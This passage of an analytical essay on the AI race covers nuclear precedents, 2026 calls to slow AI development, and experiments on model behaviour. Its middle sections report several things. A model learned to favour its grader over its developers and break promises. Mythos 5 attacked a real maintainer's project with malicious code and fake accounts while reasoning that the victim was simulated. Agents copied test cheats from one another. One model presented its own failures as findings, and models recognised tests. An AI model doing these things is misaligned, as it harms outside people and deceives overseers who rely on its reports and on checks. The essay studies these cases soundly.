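The comparison has influenced policy. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first.

Spying should matter at least as much in AI as it did in the race for the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about its design, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that spying saved the Soviet project one to two years. Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors, whereas someone who steals an AI model gets the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

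Rivals are also likely to misjudge each other's progress. In 1944 the American science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant thought another capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need as long as 20 years. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still put the most probable date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1953. An American plane had already collected radioactive dust from the explosion, and scientists soon identified it. A secret AI training run releases no radioactive dust, so a government could remain wrong about a rival's progress for longer.

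Governments would probably also be reluctant to use force. Truman held back against a country that had no atomic bombs, and an American president would now face China, which has hundreds. But this is no reason to expect the same restraint from an AI acting for itself.

The most important differences are in the technology. Bombs did not design better bombs, so the American lead did not grow by itself. A lead in self-improving AI might, so an AI leader could do more than the nuclear case suggests. A bomb also has no goals. Its owners had to guard it from theft and accidents, but they did not have to check whether it was deceiving them, as the owners of an AI might.

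Rendall and colleagues therefore describe three dangers in an AI race. They consider two of them, being overtaken and starting a war, familiar from earlier arms races, and the third, losing control of the AI, new. The closest nuclear precedent they give for losing control is the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating launch decisions, but it followed a plan that people had chosen. The United States would still face the danger of losing control if it had a monopoly on superintelligence.

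Stopping would also cost more. Atomic bombs earned their makers nothing, whereas AI companies make money from the same systems that might become dangerous.

### The call to pace the frontier

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

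On 28 July about 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. They warned that automated research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone.

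They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement came soon after OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Amodei went further on 12 September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Now he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

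1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The essay does not propose a halt to training.

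Within nine hours, the heads of rival companies had replied. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development, and Hassabis supported the direction but said the details needed work (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Altman also promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI. None of these replies included a speed limit or a date. Six days before the essay appeared, OpenAI had written in *Research acceleration* (2026) that rapid self-improvement was not necessarily something to pursue, but the same post set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

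### The objections

American officials objected that a slowdown would help China. Trump said the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. He gave the same reason in May for cancelling the signing of an earlier version of an AI order, telling reporters he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead (Fortune, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because of China and thought AI companies could regulate themselves.

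Amodei accepted part of this objection. He wrote that democracies could slow down by no more than their lead over China without letting Chinese projects pull ahead. He saw that lead as time the United States could use for safety, whereas Trump saw it as something to protect. The leader argument depends on leaders seeing their lead as Amodei does.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* replies that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. How much of the US lead would remain depends on how large it is and how much Chinese progress relies on American models.

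Chinese commentators saw the calls as an attempt to hold China back. The state-run *Global Times* quoted the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who argued that companies struggling to stay ahead want everyone else to slow down. "No company will actually slow down," he said. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, adds that Amodei wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China. This gives the suspicion some support. It is hard to persuade a rival to join a slowdown that comes with a plan to keep it behind, and Baruch faced the same difficulty. The Chinese Foreign Ministry dismissed the debate as fearmongering, but also called for countries to develop AI jointly.

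Some American critics thought the leading companies were protecting themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation for their own benefit.

The media scholar Dave Karpf, by contrast, wants stronger regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei made his proposal. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objects to Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to bank supervisors, who are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

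A company's interest in a proposal makes its promises less credible when there is no penalty for breaking them, though it doesn't show that the proposal is wrong. The companies did face financial pressure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that AI shares fell in the week after the essay. Its expert, Connor Martin, thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, with neither OpenAI nor Anthropic willing to slow down without assurances about the other.

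### The antitrust suit and OpenAI's pauses

An agreement between competitors to slow down can also be illegal. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement. The plaintiffs and Ma probably can't both be right, because the plaintiffs objected to an agreement that Ma thought no company would keep.

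Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, found that most antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Whatever a court decides, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to be cautious about any agreement on speed.

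OpenAI had meanwhile paused some of its own work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training that uses rewards), as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that its frontier training has since run without live internet access, and that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

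These pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work without waiting for its rivals, so Ma's prediction was too strong in that respect. But the first pause lasted only two weeks and the second 11 days, and the second was a response to a specific failure. Amodei wanted a year or two for alignment research, and a company that accepts an 11-day pause may still refuse one that long.

### What had changed by December

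On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with the heads or senior executives of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in outside auditors and give a board committee oversight of the whole system. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start". None of the four measures limits how fast a company may develop AI.

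Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a possible law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement. A law could supply the penalties that Karpf found missing. Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

The table shows how far each measure had got by early December.

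| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic has begun working with them; OpenAI has promised to admit them |
| Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Six companies have agreed to them voluntarily |
| A hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents | The White House has taken steps to establish it |
| Shared data on how fast models are improving | OpenAI and Anthropic exchange it but disagree about how to measure progress |
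| A common rule for when companies must slow down | OpenAI and Anthropic have not agreed on one |
| An American law that limits the speed of development | Amodei has proposed an outline |
| A speed limit agreed with China | Amodei has proposed it as the hardest kind of agreement to reach |

The exchange of data is the most recent change. Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026), published on 8 December, reports both the exchange and the disagreement. The exchange is a useful first step because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can sustain restraint only if they quickly notice when one of them breaks it.

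Competition also limits what outsiders can learn. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the research organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason during a race, but as a result rivals and the public have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

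### What a lead did in each case

The American nuclear monopoly is a counterexample to the claim that a leader several years ahead will stop its rivals. The United States had too few bombs to do so easily, and its government wasn't willing to try. The monopoly doesn't refute the claim about a decisive strategic advantage, because the United States never had one. A president with a superintelligence able to disarm China without killing anyone would face a very different choice from Truman's.

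The companies' experience bears on a different question, whether rivals can restrain themselves when no one is far ahead. So far they have agreed on inspections more easily than on speed. Amodei thinks a leading company can pull the others toward better safety practices, but he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic's strategy leads others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward safety. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place, and Amodei partly agrees. If so, the benefits of setting an example don't justify all the risks of getting ahead.

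Cold War history offers some hope that rivals could reach an AI agreement without a dominant leader. Amodei compares a limit on self-improvement with the treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. The superpowers signed the first such treaty in 1972. By then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, so neither side had to accept permanent inferiority, and each could count the other's missile silos by satellite. An AI agreement would need a comparable way to check compliance.

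The absence of nuclear war since 1949 is weaker evidence that rivalry is safe. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through the 77 years since the Soviet test would be

0.99⁷⁷ ≈ 46%

Survival is therefore unsurprising even at a risk that would be intolerable over several centuries. Rendall and colleagues warn that the long peace has made governments complacent about deterrence, and that early success in aligning AI could have the same effect.

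The attempt to slow AI is only a few months old, and its supporters might still agree on a limit. A company that kept to a slower pace for months while a rival caught up would be a stronger test, but the pauses at OpenAI were too short for that.

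## What experiments on AI systems show

The case for extinction depends on AI systems acquiring goals nobody intended, and the case for a single leader depends on several powerful systems being more dangerous than one. Nobody can test either claim on a superintelligence, but in 2026 researchers tested weaker versions of both on existing models.

### Learning to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores a language model's work. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they want, but it could instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model behaves like the model developers hoped for as long as the grader rewards what they want.

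Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), of OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether a model follows its grader or its developers by changing what it believed each of them wanted. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they made two copies of one model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewards finishing the task above all else, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The second set reverses these preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task in which they had to choose between finishing the work and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor. A model that followed its grader would break the promise more often after training on the first set, while one that followed its developers would break it more often after training on the second.

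The team tried this on two stages in the training of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to favor the grader over users or developers also rose during training. When the documents described a conflict only between users and developers, their effect on the model changed little over training, so the late model had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

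This version of o3 had no safety training, so it differs from the models OpenAI sells. The early results are also harder to interpret than they look in the table, because both sets of documents made the early model more honest. Højmark and colleagues suspect the documents drew its attention to honesty in general. Newer models can also recognize the setup. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user, so the method could miss reward-seeking in the models where it matters most.

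The experiment is still good evidence that training can produce aims that developers did not intend. More training may not remove them, since a reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards scores as well as an aligned one. But aiming for a high score on the present task is very different from aiming to control the world. The method gives the same result whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect a long-term aim. MIRI's argument is about systems with long-term aims, and the experiment doesn't show that o3 had one.

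### An attack on a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether new models could be misused for cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July 2026. Some of the AI agents in a routine test had been acting against real people and organisations.

The worst case involved Mythos 5, an Anthropic model assigned to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that a target relies on. The model submitted malicious code to a real project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that a human rejected the code and that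 investigators found no real-world harm.

The attack was one of several unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts such actions in 9 of 43 runs of Mythos 5, about a fifth. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released models. Those conditions made it possible for the model to act against outsiders, but they don't explain why it tried to.

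In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for AISI with a simulated internet to look for the reason. Agents on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far. The investigators added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, then let the model continue. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

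After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but even after 16 edits it still attacked in every run. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked after answering that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models clearly showed the gap.

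Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated, and gave poor reasons. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, which human programmers also use. Every clearly invalid argument the investigators found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to complete the task. They admit that their evidence for the cause is indirect, since they had no information about Anthropic's training methods and relied heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not be accurate.

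This kind of reasoning is a problem for oversight. Developers use automated monitors to look for bad intentions in a model's reasoning, but a model that has convinced itself its victim is imaginary may express none. Anthropic had already found that one of its monitors would probably have missed similar behaviour by Mythos 5 in a different incident.

### Whether newer models behave better

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out how common such attacks were. In each challenge, the model had a permitted target and an opportunity to attack someone else. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

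| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
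| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

On a hopeful reading, developers find such faults and fix them. Mythos 5.1, the successor to the model that caused the incident, almost never attacked. Opus 5.5 never did, and it was also the only model that did not attack in the replays. If each serious failure leads to a large improvement in the next model, the extinction argument becomes much weaker, at least while failures are small enough for humanity to survive.

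But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. The investigators therefore couldn't tell whether the newer models had better goals or were better at recognizing a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

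Anthropic's own tests showed a smaller improvement. eWeek reports that the company found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs of Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% for the earlier model. That 30% is a hundred times AISI's figure for Mythos 5.1. The two sets of tests used different scenarios and may have counted different actions, so neither figure reliably estimates how the model would behave elsewhere.

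OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported the increase in September, based on testing before the model's release. GPT-5.5's 0% is not very reassuring, because practical obstacles usually stopped it, and a more capable model with the same tendencies might have overcome them. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it had worked out that nobody could be hurt.

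Test awareness can therefore bias the results either way. A model may behave worse than it would in real life if it thinks its victim is imaginary, or better if it thinks it is taking an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This is sensible because Mythos 5 made the same claim about a real person.

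### How far this is from a takeover

Severe cases appear to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of Claude's activity, which found four incidents in which a model had gained unauthorized access to a real organisation's systems, and no others as serious. The search did not include the AISI incident. In all four incidents, Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The total number of records makes the danger look smaller than it is, because it includes much activity in which Claude had no opportunity to reach anyone. The company's first search covered about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which internet access seemed possible, and found three of the four incidents, or about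 one per 47,000 records.

RAND's researchers listed four things an AI would need in order to cause human extinction. Mythos 5 tried one of them, deceiving people into helping it, on a very small scale, and failed when a human rejected the code. It had no control over physical systems and could not have kept itself running without people. It was apparently trying to complete a hacking challenge, which does not require any goal about what happens afterwards.

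The setting also encouraged the behaviour. Hacking challenges reward a model for breaking into systems, so it can move from a permitted target to a forbidden one more easily than it could in bookkeeping, for example. Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence about other kinds of work.

The incident is more relevant to a weaker claim in the extinction argument, that a capable system may treat limits on its behaviour as obstacles to its task. Mythos 5 did this while pursuing an ordinary assigned goal. A much more capable system with the same habit could do serious damage while running a company or a power grid, even if it was not seeking power over people. Extinction would take far more than that, and no experiment so far has tested whether such a habit would develop into the lasting goals that MIRI expects.

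### How cheating spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run many AI agents together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, asked whether bad behaviour by one agent spreads to the rest. The study's 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Agents were instructed not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain why if they could not finish.

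When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams that shared a record of each member's code and whether it was accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Cheating could also carry over to new work. When agents moved on to a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared (39% compared with 32%).

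Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Team size alone made almost no difference to how often agents cheated, and the information in front of them mattered much more, so these results do not quite show that AI systems behave worse in groups. With an empty record, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. Telling lone agents that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat. When the record presented a cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, not many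 fewer than the 84 of 84 that copied the same cheat from a teammate.

A group makes behaviour worse mainly by exposing many agents to one agent's cheat, but good behaviour can spread in the same way. In one experiment, a single cheater whose code had no label led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 when one honest teammate posted a warning, and to 2 with two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite being warned.

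About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Every other model in the main comparison was also more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat, except Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This result is further evidence that newer models can behave better, though it may not hold in other settings. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

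The agents in these experiments were mostly copies of one model working on the same problems, so the experiments are weak evidence about whether rival superintelligences would fight. But they are another reason to doubt that ten AI systems would give humanity ten independent chances of an aligned one. One system's misconduct could change how the others behave, even if every system behaved well when its developer tested it alone.

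### People and language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play a game about an AI race and compared them with people who had played it in an earlier experiment. Two players act as companies, and in each round each chooses between safe development, which moves it forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves it forward by 1.5. A safe player earns 1 point if the rival is also safe and 0.6 if it isn't. An unsafe player earns 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one.

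The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and the players don't know when it will end. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, or each player gets 50 if they tie. But a winner that chose unsafe development may suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development. The loser keeps its points even if it chose unsafe development.

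These rules give the following average payoffs for players that make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Each player, if both are safe | Unsafe player against a safe one | Safe player against an unsafe one | Each player, if both are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

As in the simple race game described earlier, the unsafe choice is always better at the lowest risk, and at the two higher risks each player does best to match its rival. A high rate of unsafe choices is therefore not always a sign of recklessness.

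Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The seven models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, so they were not consistently more or less careful than people. Claude Sonnet 5 was unsafe 22% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Each model tended to use a narrow range of strategies, while people used nearly all of them. A government or company that let an AI run its side of a race could get very different behaviour depending on the model it used.

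Pham and colleagues warn that making legal moves doesn't prove a model understands the game. They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Its rate of unsafe choices varied between 0% and about 33% depending on the story used to present the same game. The larger models may understand the game better, but their choices could also depend on the wording.

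The game also leaves out the main feature of an existential catastrophe, because in a setback the winner loses its points and nobody else is harmed. It measures whether players will gamble with their own winnings, and a player who does might not gamble with everyone's lives.

In races with three to five players, unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players, so the results do not clearly support the idea that more rivals make a race more dangerous. The effect of being ahead was also inconsistent. With no instructions about its character, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20% of the time when leading and 33% when in last place, as the leader argument would predict. When the prompt described the company's executive as a strong risk-taker, the order reversed, with 63% when leading and 50% when in last place. That one-sentence description changed this model's choices more than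 its position in the race did.

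## What measurements of AI development show

Experiments on existing AI models show how they behave, but not how quickly developers are replacing them with stronger ones. Since the summer of 2026, companies and outside evaluators have published figures on how much AI contributes to AI research. Other figures measure AI's effect on the wider economy and the gaps between rivals.

### How much of the work Claude does

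Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026) reports that the share was above 90% in September, citing a securities filing. In the same filing, Anthropic said each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

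Code is only part of AI research, so Anthropic also estimates Claude's share of all its AI research and development. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic defined "led" using a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Claude leads a task at AL4, meaning it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude was at least collaborating in over 90% of Anthropic's internal AI R&D work, but none of that work had reached AL5.

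To get these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, so Anthropic's own product was grading its own contribution. The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change, because many tasks could have been just below AL4 in February and reached it together.

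### Whether progress has accelerated

METR measured the results of the research rather than the share that AI performed. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's main finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

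METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. But researchers also use compute to test ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong reason to buy more of it as AI made researchers more productive. One model he uses is

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast. Doubling both labour and chips makes it twice as fast, with AI labour accounting for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli's calculation for Anthropic puts AI's share below half. This share matters for a software explosion because any acceleration from extra chips would disappear if the supply of chips stopped growing.

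Anthropic's test for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI to be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a filing, cited in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's central estimate supports this view, but its range extends far below a doubling. In a review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had crossed their early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

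OpenAI has also released figures for its models' pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a line to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token now rises by about 17% a year, up from 2%.

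OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so the acceleration may partly reflect better training on code. Loss also leaves out gains from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, so a developer could stay within a limit based on loss and still make its models much more capable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, listed this omission among the drawbacks of loss when he published his company's loss curve in December.

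Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also wrote that algorithmic progress accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on X that people often overestimate how much compute the company uses for training. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These reports make it more plausible that software could keep improving without much larger training runs, but Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

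### Why automation can outpace progress

Anthropic's engineers produce over 45 times as much code as in 2024, yet METR estimates that progress has only doubled. The simplest explanation is that the remaining work takes as long as before. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest doesn't change, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI did 26% of the work instantly, the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast. If it did 90% of the work ten times as fast, the whole job would go 5.3 times as fast. METR's doubling is still possible when Claude leads 26% of the work, because Claude also helps with most of the rest.

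Code can also become less valuable as engineers write more of it. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, analyzed an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time and every project needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only double the number of projects engineers could finish and the amount of code they wrote. An eightfold rise means that the proportions have changed, perhaps because engineers now write code to test ideas they would once have dropped.

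Researchers disagree about how much faster people must work to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling it would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one the company had observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough, and puts the AI Futures Project's figure at around eight. If Redwood Research is right, a company could double its pace of progress long before AI did all the research.

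Controlled experiments have not settled how much AI speeds up software developers. METR (2026) compared developers working with and without AI, but a growing number declined to take part because they did not want to work without it. METR also could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. It thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but called its data very weak evidence of how much more.

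### Epoch AI's work test

Much of the work that AI does not yet lead involves judgement, such as choosing what to study and noticing when an experiment has gone wrong. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

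In October, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded them by the standards that human employees have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They may have met the easier requirements first, so this score doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to doing the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

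*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round in November. None of the six models met the standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to be cautious about Claude's ratings of its own role at Anthropic.

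The failure on every task is less striking because Epoch AI had already removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right. Epoch AI studies the AI industry and does not build frontier models, so its tasks are only a rough guide to work at Anthropic. But errors like these would slow any research group, because someone has to find a badly designed experiment before other people or AI systems build on its results.

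### Gaps between companies

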